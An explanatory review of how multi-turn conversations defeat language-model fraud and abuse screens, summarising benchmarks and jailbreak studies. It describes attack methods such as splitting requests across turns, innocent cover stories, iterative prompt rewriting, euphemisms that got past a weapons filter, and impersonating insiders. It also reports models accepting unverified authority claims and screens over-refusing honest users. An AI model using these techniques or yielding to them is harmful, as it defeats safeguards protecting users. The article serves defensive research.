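# Multi-turn attacks on language models that screen for fraud and abuse, and the cost to honest users

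## What does a language-model screen decide, and how can a longer conversation defeat it?

A large language model is a program that learns to read and write ordinary language from very large amounts of text. Phone makers, social networks and AI companies now use such models to decide whether a message, a post or a whole conversation is fraudulent or abusive. A system that makes this decision is a *screen*. A scammer who gets nowhere with one message can send another, and a chatbot user who meets a refusal can rephrase the request. A multi-turn attack uses these further messages to get content past a screen that should have stopped it.

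A *turn* is one message and the reply to it, and a *session* is the whole conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, uses "multi-turn interaction" only for exchanges in which the model's behaviour at one turn depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones. Twenty separate questions on one subject do not qualify. In a multi-turn attack on a screen, the attacker can use each reply to shape the next attempt.

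### Four jobs

Many people encounter screens that warn them about a suspicious message and leave them to decide what to do. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes one such system, Scam Detection, which runs Google's language model, Gemini, on the phone and looks for the conversational patterns of job-offer and romance scams. Kellen (2026), in *Google Messages is Getting a Massive Gemini-Powered Scam Defense Upgrade*, reported in October that Google was adding an opt-in version that combines the model on the phone with Private AI Compute, Google's service for running larger models on remote servers. Other people ask a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others use it to commit them.

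A screen can also act as an agent in a person's place. Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them* describes Call Screen, a feature of Pixel phones that answers a call and asks who is calling and why. It then hangs up on a spam call or lets the phone ring and displays the caller's answer. Google does not specify whether a language model makes that choice, but in either case the fraudster talks to the screen directly, with no human recipient there to grow suspicious. Agents that browse the web can do more harm if deceived, since they can fill in forms and place orders. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists safeguards for the company's own browsing agent, including handing control back to the user to finalise a payment or create an account.

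On social networks, screens label posts for a moderation team. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for this work over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. By June, Meta said AI performed 50% of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), which cites the news outlet Axios. People keep the highest-stakes decisions, such as reports to the police and final rulings on appeals against the loss of an account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

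The remaining job is to filter the traffic to a chatbot. Here the attacker is the chatbot's user, and the screen checks the user's requests, the chatbot's answers, or both. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a filter for Claude models. The filter mainly targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the paper is evidence about how screens work in general, not about fraud in particular.

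### Decisions, errors and thresholds

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, limit the screen to three actions: reject, ask or comply. At every turn, it receives the conversation so far and returns one of these actions. Rejecting or complying ends the session, while asking continues it, up to a fixed number of turns. *Unsafe compliance* means that the screen does what the fraudster wants without having refused first.

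Deployed systems use variants of these actions. A warning on a phone is a refusal that the recipient can overrule, and Anthropic's filter sends a suspicious exchange to a stronger classifier before refusing anyone. Asking a question takes up an honest person's time and gives a dishonest person another turn, even though it seems like a cautious middle course.

A screen can err by letting fraud or abuse through, or by stopping an honest person. Google warns users that its Scam Detection feature may not catch every scam, and gives them a "Not a scam" button to use when it flags something honest. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest cases that the screen refuses or flags.

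Many screens first produce a risk score and act only if it exceeds a *threshold*. The five invented messages below show how the choice of threshold affects the results.

| Message | In fact | Risk score | Flag at threshold 0.8? | Flag at threshold 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank alert | Fraud | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine bank alert | Honest | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Fake job offer | Fraud | 0.6 | No | Yes |
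| Delivery notice | Honest | 0.3 | No | No |
| Dinner invitation | Honest | 0.1 | No | No |

With the threshold at 0.8, the screen catches one of the two frauds and flags no honest messages. Lowering it to 0.5 catches both frauds but also flags the genuine bank alert, so the false-alarm rate is one in three. No threshold classifies all five messages correctly, because the bank alert scores higher than one of the frauds.

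Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to describe the quality of the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random honest one. Two frauds and three honest messages make six pairs. The fake bank alert scores higher than all three honest messages, and the fake job offer scores higher than two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

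The AUROC does not account for *prevalence*, the share of all traffic that is fraudulent or abusive, which is usually small. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%. Suppose that a screen catches 90% of harmful items and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and honest items, about 99 of every 100 flags would be correct. Now suppose the same screen runs on 100,000 items at a prevalence of 0.16%, so that only 160 are harmful. It would flag 144 of these and about 998 honest items, so roughly seven in eight flags would be wrong.

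Percentages from operators need the same care. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People produced hundreds of billions of items, and for each hundred billion, the figure could mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals. Because it is a percentage of all content, readers can't use it to work out what share of Meta's removals were mistakes.

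### Four ways in which more turns can help an attacker

Many scams begin with messages that a screen has no good reason to refuse. OpenAI's investigators describe three usual stages: the ping (a cold approach), the zing (an effort to arouse enthusiasm or panic) and the sting (the extraction of money or information). Google says that romance scams also depend on gradual manipulation and lack the typical warning signs. For example, a stranger might write about a shared interest in old cameras, chat pleasantly for two weeks, mention a dealer who is about to close, and then ask for a deposit to hold a lens. By then, the screen's input includes two weeks of friendly chat, and the request resembles a favour between acquaintances. Fraud-R1, a standard set of test conversations that Jiang and colleagues build on, has scam messages that escalate over several rounds in this way.

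An attacker can also divide a request so that no single part warrants a refusal. For example, someone might ask a company's help assistant which floor the accounts team sits on, a few turns later who approves its invoices, and later still when that person goes on holiday. Each answer might be fine to give to a visitor, but from all three an impostor could learn whom to imitate and when.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) precisely defines the wider class of failures to which this belongs. The session as a whole breaks the rules, yet each turn's own risk score stays below the threshold for turns, while a score that takes the earlier turns into account would cross the threshold for sessions. Under this definition, the evidence is in the conversation, but a screen that scores turns one at a time cannot combine it. Session-level detectors try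 to do so by scoring the conversation so far. Meta describes the same logic in account activity. A login from a new place, a change of password and an edit to the profile each look harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggest that someone has stolen the account.

An attacker can split a harmful query within a single turn. Anthropic's testers found attacks that scattered the pieces through one body of computer code. A longer session mainly gives the attacker more room to spread them out.

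After a screen makes a decision, a user can dispute it. Suppose a screen labels a post as harassment. The post's author replies that the line is a quotation from a play and, when that fails, that another moderator has already approved it. If the quotation is real, it is a good reason to change the label. The claim about the other moderator is only pressure until someone checks it. A sound screen has to respond to evidence but not to persistence, and both can arrive in the same message. Mishra and colleagues sketch a related pattern in chatbots, where a user keeps reframing a restricted request as hypothetical or as research, and the answers shift from refusal to partial help and then to more. Rebuttals can also push a screen towards condemning a harmless post.

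A sender can adjust to the screen's replies, since each one gives some information about what the screen will refuse. If a marketplace assistant turns down a buyer's message because it contains an outside payment link, the buyer can leave out the link next time and ask for an email address. The new message has the same aim but lacks the feature that triggered the refusal.

Testers can easily miss this route. Li and colleagues distinguish static evaluation, which uses a transcript written in advance, from interactive tasks, in which the model's reply changes what comes next. In fraud research, an attacker in a *replay attack* sends fixed messages whatever the screen does, while an attacker in an *adaptive attack* writes each message in response to the screen's last action. Jiang and colleagues built an adaptive attacker that keeps the goal of the original scam but adjusts the tone and persuasive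 strategy. Because a rejection ends the session in their set-up, this attacker can adapt only to requests for clarification. Real fraudsters can also come back after a refusal, which this test does not cover.

### Stricter screens and more discerning ones

A screen could respond to all four routes by refusing sooner, but honest people do the same things as attackers. Real friends eventually talk about money, and customers with a complicated problem ask about it piece by piece. People whose posts were wrongly removed argue, often heatedly, and almost anyone who is refused tries different words. A screen that treats these habits as signs of fraud will catch more fraudsters but also turn away more honest users.

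A longer conversation also gives a screen more chances to flag an honest user by mistake. A screen that checks each turn separately might wrongly flag 1% of honest turns. If its errors were independent, an honest session of eight turns would have about a 7.7% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that figure, but it would still be above 1%.

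This is why safety trades off against usefulness at a fixed level of skill, where skill means how well the scores separate harmful cases from honest ones. Making a screen *stricter* lowers its threshold without changing its scores. In the table, this is the move from the fourth column to the fifth, where the screen catches the second fraud but also the genuine bank alert. A *more discerning* screen has better scores. If it could check the sender's number and so gave the genuine alert 0.4 instead of 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 would catch both frauds and none of the three honest messages.

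Anthropic's filter is a deployed example of the second kind. An earlier version checked questions and answers separately, and attackers got round it by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as, for example, food flavourings. The new version checks each answer together with its question, and in tests by human attackers that change alone cut successful attacks by more than half. A first check that uses little compute covers all traffic and passes anything doubtful to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. Over a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the earlier version. It reduced both missed attacks and false refusals, which lowering a threshold cannot do. Fraud is probably harder to screen, because a genuine bank alert resembles a fake one far more than chemistry homework resembles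 a request for a nerve agent.

In a statement to the *Guardian*, Meta also claimed that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta employees told the same newspaper that the systems often take down legitimate posts and struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, since results can improve on average while getting worse for some groups of users.

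More information does not always make a screen better at telling fraud from honest messages. When Jiang and colleagues gave their screen a structured summary of the links among senders, organisations and requests, it refused fraud earlier but also refused many more honest messages, much as a stricter screen would.

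## How well do language models resist a scam that builds up over several messages?

In February 2025, Yang, Zhu and colleagues published *Fraud-R1*, which tested whether 15 language models could recognise a scam that grew more convincing with each message. Jiang and colleagues later used scams from this test for their adaptive attacker.

### From 146 real scams to 8,564 messages

Yang and colleagues gathered real cases from news reports, social media, government lectures and older datasets. They kept 146 after discarding any without clear fraudulent intent, such as a vague job advertisement that offered health insurance and a pension plan. From these they listed the fraudsters' tactics and goals. A fake recruiter, for example, might ask for an upfront training fee, or collect personal details to steal an identity.

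The researchers gave combinations of these tactics and aims to the language model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote about 2,300 new messages, emails and posts. Some contained a warning that they were simulations, and others had blanks where a name should be. The researchers corrected these flaws by hand because either would have given the scam away. They also removed unclear cases again, which left 2,141 base messages.

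DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote each base message in three stages:

- **Credibility:** it added background detail and invented official information.
- **Urgency:** it added a deadline or a penalty for waiting.
- **Emotion:** it added an appeal to sympathy, trust or obligation.

Each stage keeps what the earlier ones added, so every scam exists in four versions. This makes 8,564 items, half in English and half in Chinese. Fraudulent services and impersonation account for 28% each, phishing for 22%, fake job postings for 14% and online relationships for 8%.

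Yang and colleagues ran the scams in two settings. In the assistant setting, they told the model only that it was a helpful assistant and asked for its advice, much as a person might show a chatbot a suspicious message. In the role-play setting, they told the model to be a particular person, based on a victim in the original cases, and asked what it would do. Role-play more closely resembles an agent that answers messages on somebody's behalf, although such an agent would not normally pretend to be its owner.

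A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each reply by whether the model under test had recognised the fraud, fallen for it, or requested more details. A request for more details led to the next version of the scam, and either of the other outcomes ended the session. A model failed if it was still requesting details after the fourth version.

### How the scores work

Fraud-R1 numbers the rounds from 0 to 3. DSR@k (*defence success rate*) is the share of all scams that the model has recognised by the end of round k. AVG(k) is the average round in which the model recognised a scam, with scams it never recognised counted as 4.

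Suppose a model is tested on ten scams. It recognises five in round 0, two in round 1 and one in round 2, and misses the other two. DSR@0 is then 50%, DSR@1 is 70%, and both DSR@2 and DSR@3 are 80%. AVG(k) is (5×0 + 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×4) / 10 = 1.2.

The two missed scams contribute 8 of the 12 points in that sum, whether the model fell for them at once or after a long exchange, so AVG(k) is a poor measure of how quickly a model detects fraud. Models missed far more scams in role-play, which alone would raise AVG(k), but Yang and colleagues concluded from the rise that models needed more rounds to detect fraud there. AVG(k) always equals 4 minus the sum of the four DSR@k values, so it adds no information to them.

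The headline figure, plain DSR, makes sense only if it means the same as DSR@3, the share of scams that a model recognised at any point. The paper's definition is different: it counts a defence as successful if the model identifies the fraud "in all four conversation rounds". Every model would score zero under that definition, because a model that recognises a scam gets no further rounds.

### What the 2025 models did

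Overall DSR ranged from 38.92% for GLM-3-turbo, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to 92.55% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives results for five of the 15 models.

| Model | Overall DSR | Impersonation, assistant | Impersonation, role-play | Fake jobs, assistant | Fake jobs, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.55% | 100.00% | 95.33% | 97.67% | 73.67% |
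| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.27% | 96.67% | 90.67% | 83.67% | 13.67% |
| GPT-4o | 75.29% | 96.33% | 77.00% | 76.67% | 1.33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.78% | 84.67% | 54.00% | 85.67% | 0.67% |
| GLM-3-turbo | 38.92% | 69.00% | 22.17% | 2.67% | 0.33% |

Every model did worse in role-play than as an assistant, in all five categories of fraud. The gap was widest for fake job postings. Of 300 such postings, GPT-4o recognised 76.67% as an assistant and 1.33% in role-play. Eleven of the 15 models recognised fewer than 2% in role-play. Overall scores hide much of the difference because they average the two settings. GPT-4o's overall 75%, for example, combines about 89% as an assistant with about 62% in role-play. Most models also recognised more scams in English than in Chinese.

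Part of the drop may come from role-play rather than a failure to recognise fraud. A model asked what a hopeful job seeker would do next may answer that the person would apply, even if it recognises the scam. Yang and colleagues did not ask the models to step out of character and say whether the advertisement was genuine, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still recognised nearly three quarters of the fake jobs, so a model could play the role without complying. If an agent with access to someone's email acted on such a scam, that person could lose money whichever explanation was correct.

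In one of the failures, GPT-4o, in role-play, read an advertisement for a home-based job forwarding parcels. It noted that the shipments were unclear, that the employer relied on referrals and that there was no formal interview, and it said it wanted to know more. At the next stage, the advertisement named well-known delivery companies as partners and added a registration number and a deadline. GPT-4o now wrote that the registration "lends credibility" to the company and that it was inclined to apply. It couldn't check any of the new details, and none of them explained the shipments. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models dropped their objections in this way.

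### What the score leaves out

A model receives the next, more persuasive version of a message only if it asks for more details, so a decisive model rarely reaches the later stages. If one model flags 90 of 100 base messages immediately, while another flags 50 and asks about the other 50, the cautious model reaches the credibility stage 50 times and the decisive one at most ten times. Their final scores combine two abilities, judging a first message and holding out under pressure, and the decisive model's score provides almost no information about the second. To measure resistance to pressure, researchers would have to send all four versions to every model regardless of its replies.

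The fixed order also makes it impossible to tell which tactic works best. The emotional appeal always comes last, after the false credentials and the deadline. If a model is deceived at that point, the cause could be any of the three tactics or the number of messages.

A more serious gap is that Fraud-R1 contains no honest cases. A program that answered every message with "This is a scam" would get a DSR of 100% and a perfect AVG(k) of 0, beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It would also reject every real job offer and every genuine bank alert. This *always-refuse baseline* is a useful check on any test of fraud resistance. If it gets the top score, a high score on that test could reflect either good judgement or general suspicion.

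Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not refusing everything, since it missed about 30% of the phishing scams in role-play. But its 92.55% score doesn't show how many honest messages it would have turned away. Its 17-point lead over GPT-4o could likewise come from detecting fraud better, from a lower threshold for calling something fraud, or from both. The judge's rules also favour wary models, because any mention of "risk" or "suspicious" counts as recognising the scam.

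Developers have since replaced all 15 models, so these percentages are out of date. Researchers have tested newer models, but with different study designs and definitions of failure.

### Scams played out between two models

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one language model play the scammer and another the target. Both wrote each message in response to the conversation so far, which makes this an adaptive attack. Each of eight models played both roles against every model, including itself, in English and in Chinese. The ten types of scam came from descriptions by China's Ministry of Public Security and included fake investments, romance scams and calls from a supposed police officer. The researchers collected 18,648 conversations, each stopped after at most ten turns.

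A scam counted as successful if the target did what the scammer wanted or agreed to do it. In one example, a target repeatedly asked an "investment analyst" for evidence that a trading platform was legitimate. It received only assurances, but still proposed a small trial and promised to make a test deposit. Two people checked the outcome of every conversation because the scammer model's own report was not reliable enough.

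Scams succeeded in 4.1% of the Chinese conversations and 5.4% of the English ones. The target explicitly called out the scam in 37.9% in Chinese and 32.6% in English. Many of the others reached the turn limit without a result. The remaining 28% in Chinese and 21% in English broke down, mostly because safety rules stopped one of the models from continuing. Excluding these breakdowns raises the success rates to about 5.7% in Chinese and 6.8% in English.

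The English results for each model as the target were as follows.

| Target model | Fell for the scam | Called it out | No result by turn 10 | Broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.5% | 61.3% | 22.6% | 14.6% |
| SparkDesk 3.5 | 1.8% | 24.7% | 47.0% | 26.5% |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 2.3% | 35.7% | 29.7% | 32.3% |
| Grok-4 | 4.2% | 43.7% | 35.6% | 16.6% |
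| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.0% | 20.3% | 58.8% | 12.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 8.3% | 22.7% | 52.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 16.5% | 22.6% | 40.7% | 20.3% |

The ranking depends heavily on what counts as a failure. DeepSeek-R1 fell for the fewest scams, so it ranks first if the aim is to avoid being cheated. Fraud-R1 would also count endlessly asking for details as a failure. By that rule, DeepSeek-R1 would have defended itself in only 30% of conversations, about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first measure seems closer to what matters for an agent that handles someone's money, but a screen that should warn a person has to do more than keep the scammer talking.

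Models often resisted the scam without trying to end the conversation. Yuan and colleagues grouped the conversations by the tactics in them and found that targets commonly refused to move to a private app or asked for proof of identity. The targets seemed ready to end the conversation in none of the 6,310 Chinese conversations and 1.8% of the 7,452 English ones. The grouping was coarse, since each conversation had only one topic, but the result is consistent with the large number of conversations that reached the ten-turn limit. Ten turns is also short compared with a romance scam, which can last for months, and a stalemate after ten turns might have ended differently after a hundred.

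Yuan and colleagues warn against treating their success rates as estimates of real risk or as a security ranking. Their sample prompt told the target to behave like an ordinary shopper and to use placeholders instead of real account details. That instruction might have made the model more careful, or it might have made giving in seem harmless. They also left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to write scam messages from the first turn. The study therefore doesn't measure how well GPT models resist scams, and their refusal to write scams is little evidence of whether they can spot them. This study had no honest callers either, so a target could have scored perfectly by accusing every caller of fraud.

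### Refusing to help a fraudster is a different test

In the experiments described so far, the fraudster writes to the model or to the person it protects. In much of the other research, the fraudster is the model's user and asks it for help with a crime. A system that screens chatbot traffic has to deal with such users, but a model can be good at refusing to help them and still fail to detect a fake invoice.

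Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, measured this kind of help at the UK's AI Security Institute. They wrote sequences of 12 prompts about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Each sequence covered six stages of a crime, from planning to expansion, with two prompts per stage. The prompts stayed the same whatever the model answered, so this was a replay attack. A judge model graded each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task almost by itself).

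Across 14 models, 88.5% of answers were refusals or contained only generic information. Another 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could have used the material immediately. This share was 22.5% for two models that developers had retrained to remove their safeguards.

Mai and colleagues also compared prompts that openly stated a criminal purpose with prompts that gave an innocent one, such as preparing a security presentation. Both versions split the crime into the same 12 steps, and only the stated purpose differed. The innocent version raised the average score for usable material by 0.86 points. This is good evidence that a cover story works, but it does not show how much the splitting helped, although Mai and colleagues present the result as the effect of breaking a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

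Models sometimes detected the pattern across turns. When asked about software for collecting information on a target without leaving traces, one model refused, citing the progression of questions as a sign of malicious intent. In another run with the same prompt, the same model gave technical details, so a fraudster who can start again could get an answer despite an earlier refusal.

*FinSafetyBench* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates, but with a stronger attack. Its 1,881 requests ask for help with financial crimes or breaches of professional ethics, and many come from court judgments. General-purpose models complied with almost none of the requests when they were sent unchanged. The researchers then used automated methods to disguise them. One method, PAIR, has a second language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt based on the first model's answers. Here it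 made five parallel attempts, each with three rounds of rewriting.

On a sample of requests, PAIR got full compliance from GPT-5.1 in 35.27% of the financial crime cases and from DeepSeek-V3.2 in 89.45%. For ethical violations, the figures were 66.67% and 70.67%. Hou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a judge model rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, so these figures exclude partial help. The attacker gets many tries at finding one good prompt and does not need to build up a relationship or a story, so the results show what persistence can achieve but provide little evidence about scams that unfold within a conversation.

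### When the user lies about who they are

A fraudster can also deceive a model to get its help, for example by posing as a colleague. Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, included this tactic in CNFinBench, a collection of financial tests for language models that contains 321 attack conversations of four turns each. The attacker is another language model, which chooses a new tactic after each reply. In 171 conversations, the attacker seeks help with committing a crime or breaking rules. In 100, it poses as an employee or trusted user to get data or permissions it should not have. In the remaining 50, it tries to distort the model's financial judgement, for instance through fear of missing a profit.

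A model fails here if it breaks a rule. Each conversation starts with 100 points, and judge models deduct points for violations, taking off more for those that are serious or continue across turns. Higher scores indicate safer behavior. Across all 22 models, the average number of violations rose by 159% between the first turn and the second. When the attacker posed as an insider, the average rose from 0.25 to 0.95 violations per conversation and reached 1.40 by the fourth turn.

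These increases look dramatic partly because they start from a low baseline. The attacker uses the first turn to set the scene, so the model has less to get wrong. A fair comparison would test the model on the final request with and without the earlier turns.

GPT-5's results suggest that the type of attack matters more than the number of turns. It scored 98.8 and 99.9 on two sets of single harmful prompts. In longer conversations, it scored only 44.6 against the supposed insiders but 95.3 against attacks on its financial judgement. Both kinds of conversation had four turns and were scored on the same 100-point scale. Ding and colleagues think that models accept claims about identity too readily and tend to help anyone who appears to work for the same organisation. No model scored above 61.9 against the supposed insiders.

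CNFinBench also makes it possible to directly compare how well models refuse harmful requests and how well they detect fraud. One of its tasks gives models 154 records of online payments and asks which are fraudulent. DeepSeek-V3 did best, classifying 71.6% correctly, although its scores for refusing harmful prompts were unremarkable at 68.4 and 71.8. GPT-5, which was nearly perfect at refusing, classified only 26.2% of the payments correctly. Ding and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which may have cut off models that reason at length before they answer. Even so, these results are a reason not to use one ability as a measure of the other.

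The safety reports that developers publish with a release cover newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, reports tests of Mythos 5.1 on many kinds of harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 did about as well over several turns as its predecessor, Mythos 5, but slightly worse than other recent Claude models on single harmful requests. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour was similar to that of the previous version, Opus 4.8. These summary judgements cover harmful requests in general, and again concern whether the model helps a user who means harm.

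Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests about sensitive subjects. A model that refused everything would fail that part of the evaluation. But in a separate behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. A fraudster who poses as a manager relies on this weakness, which a model can have even if it refuses nearly every openly criminal request.

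## Do extra turns weaken a screen, or only give the attacker more tries?

Models in CNFinBench broke far more rules on the second turn than on the first, and in FinSafetyBench an attacker that kept rewriting its requests got much further than one that sent them unchanged. Neither result shows why the extra messages helped. Suppose an impostor sends ten messages to a screen that guards a company's accounts mailbox, and the tenth gets through. The screen may pass a small share of such messages at random, in which case the impostor simply had ten tries. The first nine messages may instead have made the screen more likely to accept a tenth that it would have refused on its own. Or the impostor may have used the replies to write a better message, which would have passed even if sent first.

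The three explanations, *attempts*, *carry-over* and *adaptation*, need different remedies. Limiting the number of messages from one sender addresses repeated attempts. Carry-over requires a screen that judges the latest request as strictly as a first one, and adaptation requires refusals that reveal less about their reasons.

### How far chance alone can go

If a screen wrongly passes each fraudulent message with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages gets through is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 5% and n = 10, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the attacker succeeds about 40% of the time. This eightfold increase comes entirely from the extra tries, since the screen is as good on the tenth message as on the first. Comparing a 5% success rate for single messages with a 40% rate for ten-turn conversations therefore doesn't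 show that conversation weakens the screen.

The fair comparison for a ten-turn attack is therefore ten separate attempts, each in a fresh session, counted as one success if any of them gets through. If both methods succeed 40% of the time, the extra turns only gave the attacker more tries. If the ten-turn conversations succeed 60% of the time instead, extra tries don't explain the additional 20 points.

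Researchers have to run those separate attempts because they can't calculate the result from the average value of p alone. For example, two screens could each wrongly pass 20% of scam messages on a single try. If one always passes the same fifth of the scams and blocks the rest, ten tries at each scam still get only 20% of them through. If the other has a 20% chance of passing any scam on each try, ten tries get about 89% of them through.

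Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of difference in tests of jailbreaks, attempts to make a chatbot do something its developer tried to prevent. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an old Meta model, and varied how randomly the models chose their words. A single answer was harmful about 20% of the time at almost every setting. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose as word choice became more random, because requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one.

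Repeating a plain request can succeed almost as often as much more elaborate attacks. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to one of the Llama 2 models 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study gave 17 jailbreak methods about as many tries on the same model, and the best reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful. Still, when a method beats a single plain request, much of its advantage may come from the number of tries.

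The same problem affects attacks that use a conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published multi-turn jailbreak methods on four models, including GPT-5. Under a loose limit, each method could send up to 50 messages and, if its design allowed, abandon a failed conversation and start again. Under a tight limit, it could send only ten and could not restart. The tight limit lowered the success rates of three methods by 12 to 36 percentage points on every model, and those of the other two by no more than eight. Much of the first three methods' success came from extensive searching. The smaller drops for the other two don't prove that conversation itself helped, because ten messages still gave them ten tries.

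Some evidence suggests that longer conversations weaken a screen. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that human testers at the data company Scale AI, who could converse freely with four specially defended models, got past them far more often than automated single-message attacks did. But up to three people worked on each request, for up to 30 minutes each, so the human attacks differed from the automated ones in the number of tries and in skill as well as in the number of turns.

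*MultiBreak* (2026), a large collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports success rates for a single attempt, counting a whole conversation as one attempt. Conversations succeeded more often than single messages, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, the collection groups conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so the six-turn group consists of cases in which six turns had already worked. The single messages were also written by a separate program and may have been worse attacks.

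### Measuring the risk at each turn

One direct test for weakening measures the chance of failure at each turn among sessions that have not yet failed, which statisticians call the *hazard*. If h(t) is the hazard at turn t, the chance of getting through n turns without a failure is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)). When the hazard is always p, this becomes (1 − p)^n, the formula for repeated attempts against a screen on which earlier turns have no effect. If earlier turns weaken the screen, the hazard rises as the session goes on.

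Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied this measure to nine models. After a model answered a factual question correctly, they sent it up to eight follow-ups that pressed it to change its answer, for example by citing an expert or claiming that everyone disagreed. The hazard varied over the conversation. It was much higher when a follow-up differed sharply in meaning from the one before, but lower when the conversation had already changed a lot in total.

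The researchers infer that models adapt to a shifting conversation. But the same pattern could appear even if models don't adapt, since a model that has withstood several abrupt changes probably knows the answer well.

Sorting makes hazards hard to interpret for screens too. Suppose that 50 of 100 scams can never get past a screen and the other 50 each have a 20% chance at every turn. The average hazard at the first turn is 10%. By the sixth turn, only about 16 of the scams that can get through are left, alongside all 50 that can't, so the average has fallen to about 5% even though the screen treats each scam exactly as it did at the start. The average hazard can therefore fall even while a screen is weakening. A rise is harder to explain without weakening, unless the attacker's messages also improved.

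A small pilot in *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found what looks like a falling hazard. In 15 conversations, a language model trained to write attacks pursued five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three attacks succeeded in the first round and one in the second. The other 11 conversations reached the tenth round without a success, and the refusals tended to become firmer.

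The attacker succeeded in the first round of 3 of the 15 conversations, or 20%. If that rate had held in each later round, about 89% of the conversations would have ended in a success by round ten, but only 27% did. Ten messages in one session helped this attacker far less than ten independent attempts would have. Fifteen conversations are too few to say much about any one model. The attacker also had weaknesses, since it had been trained on single messages and in three rounds produced a refusal instead of an attack.

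### The same request with a different history

Carry-over is easiest to see when the final message stays the same and only the earlier turns change. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine models this way. The title refers to a persuasion technique in which someone asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for less. Each of the 60 final requests was for a critical opinion about a type of institution. In separate conversations, every model received each request on its own, after answering a harmless question on the same subject, and after refusing a larger version of the request. The judges saw only the final request and its answer.

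The table gives the share of final requests that five of the models answered.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Extra attempts and adaptation can't explain these differences, because only the answer to the last message counted and its wording never changed. Earlier turns do affect later decisions, but they can make a model either more or less likely to answer. After refusing the larger request, Opus 5 was more than twice as likely to answer the smaller one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped answering it. Opening with a harmless question, as a scammer might in the hope of getting an answer, made all nine models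 less likely to give one.

Asking for opinions about institutions is very different from attempting fraud, and Jordan chose questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused. The technique also didn't significantly increase any model's compliance with requests that models had refused in public safety tests, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. An attacker therefore can't count on a refused first request to help with the second, and testers may find an effect in one model but not in another.

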